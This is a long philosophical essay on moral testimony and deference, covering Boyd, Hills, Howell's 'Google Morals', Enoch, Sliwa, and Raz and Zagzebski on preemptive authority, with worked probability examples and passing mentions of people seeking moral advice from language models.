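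According to Boyd, Sarah and Sascha each already grasp how a closely related moral claim fits with the reasons for it. They add the new information to that structure and so come to understand the new claim too, provided they take the speaker to be trustworthy. He calls such testimony cooperative because the work the hearer has already done plays a significant part in explaining and justifying what she comes to believe. Despite the name, speaker and hearer don't have to discuss the matter or even intend to cooperate, and a single sentence over dinner is enough. Boyd contrasts this with predominantly deferential testimony, in which the hearer's own contribution is small. If you know nothing about Frida Kahlo and someone tells you that she died in 1954, almost all your justification comes from that person.

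One objection is that Audrey supplies only a premise, and Sascha reaches the understanding by his own inference. Boyd draws a similar distinction. If a co-worker tells you that you are obliged to join the union because of poor conditions elsewhere in the company, her testimony is the source of your knowledge of the obligation, but if she tells you only about the conditions, you have to infer the obligation yourself. He replies that Audrey told Sascha both a fact about cuttlefish and what he shouldn't do, and that testimony can still be the source of a belief when the hearer's own knowledge helps to justify it.

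Another objection is that the remarks merely caused the understanding. Boyd describes a logic student who is stuck on a proof until her professor suggests a reductio, which means assuming the opposite and deriving a contradiction. The student finds the proof and would still understand it if she stopped trusting her professor, so the professor's word doesn't justify it. Boyd thinks Sarah is different because if she came to distrust her mother, she would give up the belief about her brother and lose her understanding too.

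In both Sarah's and Sascha's cases, the moral part of the understanding seems to rest on what the hearer already grasped, so it is doubtful that testimony is its source in Boyd's sense. Sarah's brother is crying in front of her, and she already knows why causing pain is bad. Once the remark has made her notice him, she doesn't need her mother's word, just as the student doesn't need the professor's. Sascha still relies on Audrey for the claim that cuttlefish are intelligent. If she turned out to know nothing about sea creatures, he would lose his grounds for believing that claim, but he would still see why eating cuttlefish would be wrong if they were intelligent. He also doesn't need her to tell him that he shouldn't eat them, since he could have worked that out from their intelligence alone.

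His cases do show that one sentence can bring a prepared hearer to understand something new. Hills can accept this, since she says only that testimony doesn't usually pass on understanding, but it means that much depends on the hearer's preparation. Boyd notes that Sarah's reasons for not hitting her brother are too remote to help her understand why she shouldn't lie to him. So two people could read the same paragraph from a language model and gain different things from it. A user who has thought about promises but never about casual ones may need only the remark that a promise made over dinner counts too, while another user may take it as just one more thing the model says.

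### Acting on reasons known second-hand

Understanding might matter less if people could act well on reasons that they know only from someone else, as Jones and Schroeter believe they can. Their paper answers Steinig (2012), whose *Experts, Teachers and Their Epistemic Roles in Normative and Non-normative Domains* rejects an earlier version of their view. As they describe his argument, testimony is the bare assertion that something is so, and a speaker who adds reasons is arguing or instructing instead. They reply that a speaker can also assert that one thing is a reason for another, and that a hearer can take this on trust, just as a patient can take it on trust that a certain treatment is best for her cancer. They would count this as testimony as long as the hearer's justification rests on the speaker's authority. They also recognize cases in between, in which the hearer partly grasps why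 the reason counts but still has to rely on the speaker.

Jones and Schroeter show why second-hand reasons are worth having with the example of a committee hiring a philosopher. The members have agreed that philosophical excellence is a central criterion. The philosophers argue that one candidate is clearly the best, but the Dean, who comes from another field, can't see it and threatens to block the appointment. He thinks he is being conscientious, but Jones and Schroeter think he trusts himself too much and should accept the philosophers' judgement. He could then support the candidate because her work is excellent, even though he knows this only from the philosophers. Jones and Schroeter believe that joint moral decisions often call for the same kind of limited trust, because a person's moral competence may be patchy. Someone experienced in applying the concept of justice in public life,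 for example, may be much less perceptive about justice within a family.

Hills would say that the Dean is responding to the philosophers' word rather than to the excellence itself. She distinguishes in the same way between a doctor, who prescribes a medicine because it is effective, and a patient, who takes it because the doctor said to. Whether the Dean's vote, or a comparable moral act, would earn less credit for this reason is a question about moral worth. Whatever the answer, he would be no better at judging philosophy afterwards. He would have to ask again at the next search, and Jones and Schroeter accept that people who know reasons in this way must keep relying on their informants.

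A bare verdict can still be enough for understanding if someone already has the reasons, as Sarah did, or goes and looks for them. Most people who ask for advice because a question puzzles them will need someone to give them reasons to understand the answer. But the reasons may not be enough. Boyd discusses an example from Andreas Mogensen in which a friend tells Danielle that a war is unjust and explains why, and Danielle takes the explanation on trust too. Mogensen thinks this makes her dependence on her friend no less problematic. Danielle can now repeat why this war is unjust, but she may not be able to judge whether another war is.

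## Whether it is wrong to defer on moral questions

Danielle accepted on trust both her friend's verdict that the war was unjust and the explanation for it, so she may not be able to judge the next war well. That doesn't mean she did anything wrong by believing her friend about this one. People who object to moral deference can mean at least three things, and an argument for one may not support the others.

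- Deferring is impermissible. You break a duty when you settle a moral question by taking someone's word for the answer.
- Deferring is less than ideal. You may be right to do it, but it would have been better to reach the same belief in another way. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, compares this to using a flathead screwdriver because you don't have the Phillips you would have preferred.
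- Deferring is harmful as a habit. Doing it once costs you little, but if you do it regularly you become worse at judging moral questions, or a worse person.

Few philosophers hold that deferring on moral questions is always impermissible. Howell points out that young children have to defer to become moral agents, and that adults should defer in emergencies when doing nothing would be disastrous. At the other extreme, Sreenivasan (2015), in *A plea for moral deference*, sees nothing objectionable in taking advice from someone who knows what you should do when you don't. Philosophers who find a special problem in moral deference are usually called "pessimists", and those who don't are called "optimists", although Lee, Robson and Sinclair, in *Moral Testimony as Higher-Order Evidence*, point out that positions between the extremes form a spectrum.

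### Moral worth

Kant compared two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. Only the dutiful shopkeeper's action has moral worth, which is the credit an action earns by being done for the reasons that make it right. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him that doing so is right. He may mean well, but she thinks his action lacks moral worth too. Her argument runs:

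1. An action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right.
2. A person who acts on pure moral testimony acts because someone told her that the action is right.
3. Someone's having told her so is not one of the reasons that make the action right.
4. So an action done on pure moral testimony has no moral worth.

Even if this argument is sound, it shows only that deferring is less than ideal. All three shopkeepers give the right change, and nobody has a duty to earn moral credit at every sale. Lee and colleagues add that someone who does the right thing without knowing why it is right doesn't necessarily deserve blame, and may deserve some praise for doing it because it was right.

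Hills had earlier called it "unacceptable" for a mature adult to refuse to think moral questions through, but her 2013 essay concludes only that some people should exercise what moral understanding they have, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. She compares moral judgement with temperance. A temperate person would have one glass of wine and stop. Some people who lack that virtue should try to do the same, because they will manage it and come closer to being temperate, but others shouldn't try because they will fail.

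Howell rejects the second premise because it confuses how a person learned something with why she acts. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said so, but Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. She may have forgotten where she learned it. This is a fair point about Sally, but it may not be enough for Hills's opponents. If lying is wrong because it betrays people's trust, then the betrayal is the reason to tell the truth, and Sally might never have thought about that. She acts on the verdict, which is better than acting on the priest's authority, but she still isn't responding to what makes the verdict true.

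Julia Markovits rejects the third premise. According to Hills, Markovits argues that the right action for you depends on your evidence. A doctor with good evidence that a medicine will be the most effective has good reason to prescribe it, even if it turns out to have unexpected side effects. Once she tells her patient to take it, he has good reason to take it. If he does so for that reason and with the right sort of motive, he has done the right thing for the right reason. In the same way, a trustworthy friend's word that you should keep your promise could help make it right for you to keep it.

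Hills answers with her distinction between responding to how well the medicine works and responding to the doctor's word. The doctor has medical expertise that the patient lacks, and it would be natural to say that a moral adviser has moral expertise that her hearer lacks. Hills can account for this difference by saying that the adviser's action has moral worth and the hearer's doesn't, but she doesn't see how Markovits could account for it.

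Markovits might say that the doctor's greater knowledge earns no extra credit. A father who gives his daughter an antibiotic at three in the morning, because the doctor told him to keep to the schedule, deserves as much credit as a father who is a pharmacologist and does the same. But he already knows why his daughter's recovery matters, and relies on the doctor only for the medical facts. A shopkeeper who needs to be told that short-changing customers is wrong relies on someone else for the moral judgment itself. So the medical comparison works best for people who already care about the right things and need help only in seeing what those things require.

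### Google Morals

Howell is happy to let Google Maps direct him around New York. He imagines an app, Google Morals, that answers moral questions just as readily, and he thinks there would be something wrong, or at least sub-optimal, with people who simply deferred to it, even if we knew it was reliable. He assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know many of them.

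How troubling this is depends on what people ask. Howell sees little wrong with relying on the app for facts, as when you ask whether eating meat is wrong because the app has better information than you do about what animals can feel. He finds it somewhat troubling to let the app weigh your values for you. For example, your parents might want to know if they were good parents, and you might ask whether to lie to them. You already value honesty and honouring your parents, and you want help only in weighing one against the other. Howell finds it most troubling to take the values themselves from the app, as when you ask what is right or wrong in the first place and adopt a value you had never held. He sets aside cases in which you follow advice without believing it, as he might wear the shirt his wife recommends without forming a view on whether it looks best.

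One explanation of the trouble is that users of the app would gain knowledge without understanding. Howell thinks this is partly right but can't be the full explanation. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, learns that it is, and works out the rest from answers like this. Ursula has no philosophical training and explains herself badly, but she reliably does the right thing and feels as she should about it. Urkel would do well on Hills's six abilities and Ursula would lack most of them, yet she has something admirable that he doesn't. One could object that Urkel doesn't understand why pain is bad. Howell replies that most people can't explain that either, and simply see that it is.

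His own explanation concerns character:

1. A virtue such as generosity is a reliable disposition to act, feel and believe in certain ways, in which the actions, feelings and beliefs support one another.
2. A moral belief that rests on someone else's word tends to lack this support. It doesn't bring the right feelings, motives and intuitions with it, and it has few connections with the believer's other moral beliefs.
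3. So a person who holds a moral belief by deference tends to fall short of full virtue in that respect.

For example, you may learn from the app that you should give a lot to people in need, and do so, but resent every payment. You know what is right and do it, but you aren't generous. Howell compares this with believing on a knowledgeable friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work while feeling nothing when you hear it. That isn't very worrying, but you would make a poor music critic.

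Howell also thinks that the need to defer can reveal something that was already wrong. If you have to ask whether suffering is bad, you probably lack the feelings that would have made it clear to you, whereas nobody thinks less of you for not knowing the way from New York to Boston. And if you can't connect a belief to reasons, you may later fail to notice that the only considerations in its favour count against something else you believe, and you will be less able to teach your children why it is true.

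Howell criticizes the person who defers, not the act. He thinks people should often defer, since they may otherwise do something impermissible, so his argument supports the view that deferring is less than ideal. Roger Crisp, another pessimist, appeals to practical wisdom, the capacity to see for oneself what a situation requires, which a person doesn't exercise when she takes a verdict on trust. Lee and colleagues cite him as a pessimist who calls such judgements problematic or sub-optimal but not impermissible.

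Hills accepts that full virtue requires the integration Howell describes, but doubts that deference is especially bad for it. You might "just see" that helping the needy is right and still not care very much, or that stem cell research is acceptable without connecting this to anything else you think. But being told that you should help the needy can motivate you, and the belief may fit well with your other moral beliefs. You might also start by trusting someone reliable and develop the feelings and connections later.

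Howell can agree that the belief may become integrated later, but he doubts that it would still be deferential, because the believer's own reasons and feelings would then support it. This reply comes close to making his second premise true by definition. It also overlooks partial deference, since a belief can fit your own reasons and feelings and still rest partly on a friend's word. If a belief can start on trust and gradually gain other support, what matters is how often this happens, and we can't learn that from Howell's examples.

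### What people owe their moral community

Other people might have their own complaint against someone who defers. Iskra Fileva (2023) defends a duty to contribute one's own judgement, and an argument for such a duty could run like this:

1. A community finds out what is right partly by comparing what its members think.
2. A member who only repeats someone else's verdict adds nothing to the comparison.
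3. Each member owes the others a contribution.
4. So a member who only repeats someone else's verdict breaks a duty to the others.

Unlike the arguments from moral worth and character, this argument would make deferring impermissible. Its first two premises have some mathematical support. Suppose eleven people each have a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly. If they judge independently and vote, the majority will be right about 75 percent of the time, but if ten copy the eleventh, the group will be right only 60 percent of the time. The loss would be larger if a whole society copied a single app, because everyone would then share the app's errors.

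But copying can also help. If the person everyone copies is right 90 percent of the time, the group does better by following her than by voting. And you can contribute your own judgement without acting on it, by telling the others that you would have sold the laptop to the stranger and then following your friend's advice. A duty to contribute therefore rules out keeping quiet or never forming a view, but it needn't rule out deferring when you have to decide.

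Howell considers a similar idea, that working out moral truths is part of a moral agent's job. A surgeon who has to operate from a textbook isn't doing her job properly, even if she follows the book flawlessly. Nor is a leading physicist who accepts a colleague's solution to a major problem without checking it. But Howell asks why there should be no division of labour in morality, since everyone has a body and people readily let doctors tell them how to look after it. He imagines a man named Gary who doesn't trust his own moral intuitions and so asks Google Morals about everything. When told that he is neglecting his job as a moral agent, Gary replies that he never signed up to be a deep moral deliberator and that he quits. If a physicist who kept deferring quit physics, nobody would have any further complaint against her, but people still find fault with Gary. Howell concludes that Gary's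 fault can't be that he is shirking a job.

People do owe each other reasons when they make moral demands. If you tell your neighbour that he mustn't eat meat and can cite only an app, he has good reason to feel that you have failed him. Howell adds that people whose moral verdicts don't fit together seem to praise and blame at random, which makes them hard to trust. These are reasons not to condemn others on another's authority, but they have less force when you defer about what to do yourself.

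### Unrecognized experts and moral disagreement

A more practical objection is that nobody knows whom to trust:

1. You should take someone's word on a question only if you have good reason to think her reliable about it.
2. There are no recognized moral experts, and you can't check a person's record on moral questions unless you already know the answers.
3. Thoughtful people disagree about many moral questions, so even someone who usually judges well may be wrong about this one.
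4. So you shouldn't take anyone's word on moral questions.

Some people reject moral expertise because they think moral truths are open to everyone. Sreenivasan replies that equal access in principle doesn't mean everyone has learned the same amount. Children rightly defer to their parents, who have learned more, and this gap doesn't disappear on the day the child comes of age. He thinks anyone with a little honesty or humility can name people who are more reliable than they are in some area of morality. Hills adds that you only need someone with the right experience and good judgement on the question at hand, not someone who is right about everything, and that such a person may not be so hard to find.

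Checking a person's record is also less of a problem than it seems. Howell points out that you could test someone on the questions you can judge and then trust her on the ones you can't. In the most advanced sciences, only a few specialists can assess each other's records, but outsiders still trust them. People also take directions from strangers without proof that the strangers are reliable.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) takes up disagreement through the case of Eleanor, who has begun to wonder about eating meat and believes a reliable friend who tells her that it is wrong. Many equally sensible people think otherwise, and if Eleanor had asked one of them, she would have believed the opposite. Sliwa agrees that Eleanor shouldn't settle the question this way, but denies that the problem has anything to do with morality. Suppose you buy a painting as a Monet and then learn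 that distinguished experts disagree about whether it is genuine. You can't resolve your doubts by picking one expert and believing her.

On controversial questions, if you can't tell who is right, taking one person's word is unjustified. Hills points out that the same doubts apply to your own opinion, so this doesn't show that you should rely on it instead. If people as sensible as Eleanor are evenly divided about eating meat, her own view is one more opinion among many. She can at least check her own reasons for mistakes, which she can't do when someone gives her only a verdict. But if she finds no mistake, and has no reason to think herself a better judge than the people who disagree, she should probably be unsure, even though she still has to decide whether to eat meat.

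Disagreement can also move people who accept the other arguments against deference. Lee and colleagues imagine ten people splitting a restaurant bill. One quickly works out that her share is £17.88, and the other nine all get £17.99. It would be strange if she stayed just as confident in her figure. Similarly, someone who thinks eating meat is wrong might become unsure after hearing that others with the same evidence disagree. She hasn't adopted anyone else's verdict, so she hasn't acquired a moral belief that she doesn't understand or that is cut off from her feelings. Objections to forming moral beliefs on trust therefore don't show that she should ignore what other people think.

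Doubt about experts can't fully explain the unease about moral deference. Almost everyone agrees that torturing people for fun is wrong, yet Howell thinks deferring about this would be worse than deferring about a controversial question. He also describes a person with moral amnesia, who has forgotten her values and discovers that she used to believe abortion was wrong. She has no special reason to think her past self was unreliable or manipulative, but simply adopting the belief still seems problematic. If she had forgotten her husband's name, she could safely take her past self's word for it.

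### Peter and other people who should ask

The best cases for deferring involve people who care about doing right and have good evidence that someone else sees the situation better. In Karen Jones's example, Peter opposes sexism but often can't recognize it. He and the women he lives with are choosing new housemates. Karen Jones thinks he should accept the women's word that some applicants are sexist, even when he can't see why. In *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, Erich Matthew Jones (2025) adapts the case to Jimmy, who serves on a hiring committee and lets his female colleagues judge which applicants are sexist. Erich Jones argues that Jimmy learns a moral fact from them.

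Peter already has the commitment that Howell's Urkel would have to get from someone else, so he acts on his own value when he takes the women's word. If he insisted on judging for himself, the women might have to share their home with a man whose behaviour they had correctly judged sexist. It is hard to see how Peter's moral worth, or the integration of his beliefs, could justify that.

Sliwa argues that such cases are common. Tom and Sara are planning a wedding and wonder whether it would be fair to ask his parents, who are wealthier than hers, to pay more. Susan can't tell whether her friends are bullying a new girl in her class or only teasing her. Each of them asks a friend whose judgement they trust. They already know the relevant facts about how people will feel or react, and need help with the moral question itself. Tom and Sara would benefit from a particular answer, and Susan would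 like to think well of her friends.

Sliwa gives two reasons for trusting someone else in such situations. The first is that your own judgement may be biased, and knowing this doesn't tell you how far to correct it. Susan, for example, might overcompensate and treat a harmless joke as cruelty. The second is that the person you trust may be better at applying a moral concept. Sliwa compares this with reading X-rays, where only someone who has seen many can tell a sign of disease from a meaningless white blotch. Someone who grew up with many siblings may be quicker to notice unfairness, although this is far from guaranteed.

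Hills allows people to take moral advice, by which she means using what someone says to guide their own reflection. Sliwa replies that Tom and Sara may do better to avoid more reflection, since they could easily talk themselves into asking for the money. She also notes that people scrutinize ordinary testimony too. If your doctor recommended a spoonful of cyanide for your headache, you wouldn't just believe him. So scrutiny doesn't separate acceptable advice from suspect testimony.

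Sliwa argues convincingly that Tom and Sara may defer to a friend. But Hills can accept that biased people should sometimes defer, as her comparison with temperance suggests, and still say that it would be better if they could judge fairly for themselves. Sliwa might agree, but she would say that the fault lies in their bias and that trusting a friend is a sensible remedy.

### Whether the trust itself is odd

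Sliwa explains more unusual cases the same way. A man sees a child drowning in a lake and can't decide whether to save her, because it would ruin his expensive new suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Something is clearly wrong with this man, and Sliwa thinks it is that he needed to ask. Given how badly he judges, calling his friend was the best thing he could do. She finds the same pattern outside morality. A sexist who has met plenty of clever women and still has to ask a friend whether women are less intelligent than men also seems odd, but nobody concludes that testimony about intelligence is problematic in general.

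She adds that people sometimes seek moral advice for bad reasons. One woman consults her mother about every hard moral choice so that she can blame her when things go wrong. Another has so little confidence in herself that she leaves all her moral decisions to her husband. These cases are troubling, but they would be just as troubling if the women handed over decisions about clothes or health. Howell likewise denies that deferring in itself undermines autonomy, since a person can freely choose to defer and then freely decide whether to act on what she has learned.

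Sreenivasan gives an example that helps show whether moral deference still seems odd without basic ignorance, controversy or bad motives. A man's poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and needs somewhere to stay. The man's flat is tiny and there is a baby in it. He could let his cousin sleep on the floor, pay for a modest hotel, which would be a manageable strain, or ask a friend with more space. He has no idea whether anything less than the hotel would be ungenerous. If he asks Gina, whom he knows to be a reliable judge of generosity, and does as she says, it is hard to fault him.

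Google Morals is harder for Sliwa to explain. If everyone knew that the app was reliable, they would know whom to believe on controversial questions, and the questions needn't be ones that any decent person could answer. Yet Howell and others still find something wrong with relying on it. A possible answer, which Howell credits to Mark Heller, is that people know how much moral disagreement there is, so they keep doubting the app even though they are supposed to assume that it is right. Howell isn't persuaded, because the unease seems to remain even when he stipulates that the source is an expert. Much of this dispute depends on how readers react to invented cases, and those reactions may not be precise enough to settle it.

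### The risk of wronging someone

Enoch (2014), in *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, makes a stronger claim for deference, namely that it is sometimes a duty. His argument starts from how people should act when they are uncertain, and can be set out as follows:

1. Other things equal, you must minimize the risk that you will act wrongly.
2. Sometimes you have good reason to think that another person is more likely than you are to be right about what you should do.
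3. In such a case, you minimize the risk by doing as she says.
4. So, other things equal, you must defer to her.

Suppose you get questions like the one about the laptop right 70 percent of the time and your friend gets them right 90 percent. Following your own view instead of hers raises the risk of acting wrongly from 10 percent to 30 percent, and your uncle bears much of that risk. If you ignored your friend so that you could act on reasons you fully grasped, you would be tripling the chance of wronging him for the sake of your own moral credit.

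This is a powerful objection to the claim that deferring is always impermissible. It is a weaker objection to the claim that deferring is not ideal, because you can have a duty to take the best available option and still regret that there wasn't a better one. Enoch himself thinks there is something "fishy" about moral deference that needs explaining.

Enoch's argument for deferring applies only "other things equal", so you might not have to consult Google Morals about everything, even if it judged better than you about everything. Deferring could damage your character or your ability to judge, and whether that is reason enough to decide for yourself depends on the stakes. Nobody should risk a stranger's life to improve her own judgement, but she might reasonably decide for herself how to word an awkward apology.

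You might also accept a small extra risk of acting wrongly today by deciding a moral question yourself, so that you judge better on occasions when you have nobody to ask. Trainee surgeons similarly do operations that their supervisors would do slightly better, because otherwise there would be no competent surgeons in twenty years. Accepting the extra risk is consistent with Enoch's first premise if you must minimize risk over your whole life.

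Enoch explains the fishiness in terms of emotion. Moral emotions are usually directed at the particular thing that is good or bad, such as your uncle's disappointment, and not at wrongness in general. If you know only that selling to the stranger would be wrong, you may not know what there is to feel bad about. Enoch thinks any evidence that indicates what is right but not why would cause the same unease. If a lamp reliably turned red whenever you were about to do something wrong, you would be foolish to ignore it, but there would be something strange about a person who kept her promises only when the lamp was red. Enoch's explanation is much like Howell's, but Enoch also argues that deferring can be admirable and even obligatory.

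### Deferring as a habit

Someone could accept everything Enoch says about a single decision and still worry about what happens after a thousand of them. The argument from habit needs only modest premises:

1. People learn to judge moral questions well, and stay good at it, through practice.
2. A person who takes a verdict on trust gets less practice than one who works the question out.
3. So a person who regularly takes verdicts on trust will tend to judge less well than she otherwise would.

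Moral deskilling is the loss of moral ability through lack of practice. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai worry about people who use artificial moral advisors that give recommendations without reasons. These people might act well while they had the advisor, but if they lost access to it they would be no better than before, and possibly worse. People who rely on satellite navigation also lose their sense of direction, but they may gain more useful skills in exchange. Following the philosopher Shannon Vallor, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai deny that improving other skills, such as cooking or driving, could make up for losing moral skill, because moral skill is valuable in itself.

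Howell is also concerned with the long term. He thinks virtues are like skills in that neither can be acquired by deference alone. A doctor who submits every list of symptoms to a computer may be very good at looking things up, but people go to doctors for a different skill. Virtue also demands more than skill does. A great tennis player can prefer shopping to tennis without being less skilful, but someone who would rather shop than save a drowning child isn't virtuous, however good she is at rescues.

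Optimists can dispute the second premise, because deferring is sometimes part of practising. A trainee who asks a supervisor about a difficult X-ray learns to read the next one, and Sliwa thinks people can learn to recognize rude emails or sexist remarks in the same way. People also don't usually become good moral judges by themselves. Jones observes that there are child prodigies in mathematics and music but apparently none in morality, and takes this as evidence that moral knowledge depends on instruction. Jones goes further and suggests, as a thesis worth taking seriously rather than a proven one, that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs. The lack of prodigies could equally be because moral judgement takes more years of dealing with other people than a child has had. In either case, an adult who never took anyone's word on a moral question would probably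 have learned less.

Howell thinks testimony plays a smaller part in children's moral development than it might seem, because parents mostly encourage some behaviour and discourage others until the child has the right feelings. They would be disappointed if their grown-up daughter still avoided cruelty only because they had told her to.

Whether a habit of deferring does harm therefore depends partly on how people defer, how often, and what they do with the answer, and armchair argument can't settle that. Lillehammer (2014), in *Moral Testimony, Moral Virtue, and the Value of Autonomy*, argues more generally that the legitimacy of moral testimony depends as much on contingent facts as on anything philosophers could establish in advance. Suppose Peter takes his housemates' word about twenty applicants. He may learn to judge the twenty-first for himself if he compares what he noticed about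 each man with what they noticed, but if he simply waits for their verdict each time, he will probably need them as much as he did at first.

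## How much weight a better judge's word should carry

Suppose Peter likes an applicant, but his housemates tell him the man is sexist. Peter trusts their judgement over his own, but he still has to decide whether to count his own impression as a small point in the applicant's favour or disregard it. Philosophers call the second option preemption, in which an authority's verdict replaces your own reasons. On the rival total-evidence view, you weigh the verdict together with everything else you know.

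### From laws to beliefs

The idea of preemption comes from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. If you accept the law as an authority, you stop at a red light because the law requires it, without weighing the requirement against being late for work. Raz thinks the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following her directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly.

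In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) summarizes how she extended this theory to belief. If an authority believes p, you have a reason to believe p that replaces your other reasons bearing on p, which you still remember but no longer count. You are justified in treating someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out yourself. You are also justified if you conscientiously judge that beliefs you take from her will survive your own careful reflection better than beliefs you form alone.

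Zagzebski thinks this is compatible with governing yourself, because you use your own judgement to decide whom to follow. She applies the theory to moral beliefs as well, although she agrees with Hills that an authority's testimony can't give you moral understanding. She also allows that inanimate objects such as GPS devices can be authorities.

### The track-record argument

Raz's main argument for preemption, which Lackey (2018) quotes in full in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, is about accuracy. Suppose that, on a range of questions, you make more mistakes than an authority does. You first make up your own mind, then give her answer some extra weight whenever it differs from yours. You do as well as she does when the extra weight changes your mind, but you still make more mistakes than she would when you keep your own answer. So you can match her record only by adopting her answer every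 time.

Suppose you and a better judge both answer 800 yes-or-no questions. You get 60 percent right, she gets 90 percent right, and your mistakes are unrelated to hers. You will disagree on about 336 questions, and she will be right on 288 of those. If you kept your own answer on a random half of the disagreements and followed her on the rest, you would lose 144 correct answers and gain 24 compared with always following her. Your score would be 75 percent instead of 90.

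This is a bigger loss than Raz's wording suggests. Your rate of mistakes goes up in the cases where you reject the authority's judgment, because her disagreement is evidence that you are wrong, whereas Raz expects the rate to stay the same. You are right 60 percent of the time overall, but only about 14 percent of the time when she disagrees with you.

Lackey recounts the experiments Zagzebski uses to support the argument, in which people and rats had to predict whether a light would flash red or green. When it flashed green 75 percent of the time, the rats always chose green and were right 75 percent of the time. People chose green about 75 percent of the time, which would make them right only 62.5 percent of the time.

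### What your own judgement adds

You could get the rats' score without preemption. As Lackey points out, you might weigh the authority's verdict against your own reasons and find that it outweighs them every time. You would then give the same answers as someone who ignored their own reasons, but the two policies would leave you with different levels of confidence.

If the odds start even, and you are again right 60 percent of the time and the authority 90 percent, her verdict multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or nine. Preemption therefore gives her verdict a probability of 0.90 whatever you think. If your own judgement is independent evidence, it should also count, multiplying the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, when you agree with her and dividing them by 1.5 when you disagree. Agreement raises the odds to 13.5:1, a probability of 0.93, and disagreement lowers them to 6:1, a probability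 of 0.86.

Whether to make this adjustment depends on whether your judgement carries information that the authority lacks. The 800 questions can come out in two ways, and in both you get 480 right and she gets 720 right.

| | When you agree, she is right on | When you disagree, she is right on |
|---|---|---|
| Your judgement is independent evidence | 432 of 464 (0.93) | 288 of 336 (0.86) |
| She has already taken account of everything your judgement reflects | 450 of 500 (0.90) | 270 of 300 (0.90) |

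If your judgement is independent evidence, preemption makes you a little too confident in the better judge's answer when you disagree with her and not quite confident enough when you agree. If she has already considered everything you noticed, preemption gives the right level of confidence, and adjusting for your own view would count the same considerations twice.

With these numbers, you should never prefer your own answer to hers. That could change if, on a few questions, you have seen something she hasn't. Suppose you are right 95 percent of the time on those questions. Your evidence then favours your answer by 19:1 and hers counts against it by 9:1, so your answer has a probability of about 0.68. Raz's argument excludes such cases by assuming that no other relevant information is available. His conclusion depends on this assumption, which is often false.

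Arnon Keren accepts preemption but doubts that Raz's argument for it can be carried over to belief. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), he argues that Zagzebski overlooks differences between authority over action and authority over belief. One difference, which she discusses in her reply, is that an investor must either sell a share or keep it, while a believer can also suspend judgement. If you suspend judgement whenever you disagree with the authority, you may miss some truths, but you avoid believing a falsehood. Zagzebski answers that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that you will do best to follow her in this as well. She admits that someone who cares more about avoiding error than about gaining truth could reasonably suspend judgement more often. For such a person, the small differences in the table can matter. If she believes only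 what she is at least 0.88 sure of, she should suspend judgement at 0.86, but she would believe if she followed preemption.

### When the expert has already weighed your evidence

In *Epistemic Authority*, Constantin and Grundmann defend a limited version of preemption that doesn't rely on track records. They appeal to undercutting defeaters, which show that your evidence doesn't support what you thought it did. If some widgets look red to you and you learn that a red light is shining on them, you can no longer use their appearance to judge their colour. They argue that an authority's belief undercuts your own evidence in a similar way. It gives you reason to think that someone has already evaluated that evidence better than you can, so you should stop relying on the evidence directly.

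Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, develops the argument with the example of Sara, a pupil who learns that according to Einstein two events needn't be either simultaneous or not. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Sara adds her own evidence to Einstein's verdict, her confidence will differ at least slightly from his.
2. Einstein has very probably considered her evidence already and responded rationally to all of it, so a departure from his judgement is very probably irrational.
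3. So if Sara adds her own evidence, the result will very probably be irrational.

Grundmann attaches three conditions. Sara must have no reason to think that she has relevant evidence Einstein lacks, that his verdict rests on reasons from outside his field, or that the same evidence allows more than one rational answer. He thinks laypeople facing an expert typically meet these conditions. This is plausible for a pupil learning about relativity, whose position the table's second row describes.

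It is much less plausible for someone asking a language model about her uncle. She knows how he sounded when she promised him the laptop, but the model has only what she typed. She could type more, but she may not realize which details matter, and some are hard to put into words. The third condition is also doubtful on moral questions. If two people can weigh honesty against kindness differently without either being irrational, departing from the better judge's verdict needn't be a mistake.

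### Absurd verdicts and corrupt authorities

Preemption seems to leave you no way to reject a ridiculous claim from an authority. In one of Zagzebski's cases, your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life. Zagzebski replies that you can stop treating the doctor as an authority, because you trust your belief that you shouldn't take so many pills more than you trust your judgement that the doctor is a good guide. Lackey objects that this is just weighing evidence, since you have compared what the doctor said with what you already knew and given more weight to what you knew.

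Grundmann agrees that the reply fails, even though he defends preemption. Once an authority has made a reason count for nothing, you can't use that reason to overturn the authority, just as looking harder at the widgets won't show that the light isn't red. He proposes instead that an expert preempts only your reasons within her own field. You can reject the pills because you would have heard if doctors ever prescribed such doses, and the fact that you haven't suggests that other experts disagree with yours. If a weather forecaster predicts that potatoes will fall from the sky, you can reject the forecast using what you know about physics. Grundmann's *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) likewise defends the authority of experts while leaving it open to rational scrutiny by laypeople.

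Lackey's own example is harder for Grundmann. A trusted pastor tells his congregation that women are morally inferior to men. Most people could point to other moral authorities who disagree, but Grundmann considers a community so isolated that nobody in it has heard of any. He concludes that its members should believe the pastor, since a rational belief can be false. This is difficult to accept, because a woman in that community has known many honest and generous women, and it is hard to think of better evidence on the question. A theory on which she may not use that evidence is mistaken, perhaps because it treats moral character as a field in which a pastor can be so much more expert than everyone else.

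Grundmann is right, though, that seeming absurd is a poor test of whether a claim is false. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door with no car behind it and lets her switch to the remaining one. In studies Grundmann cites, about 85 percent of people stay with their first choice, although switching would double their chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3. Mathematicians say to switch, and people who reject that answer because it looks obviously wrong will usually lose.

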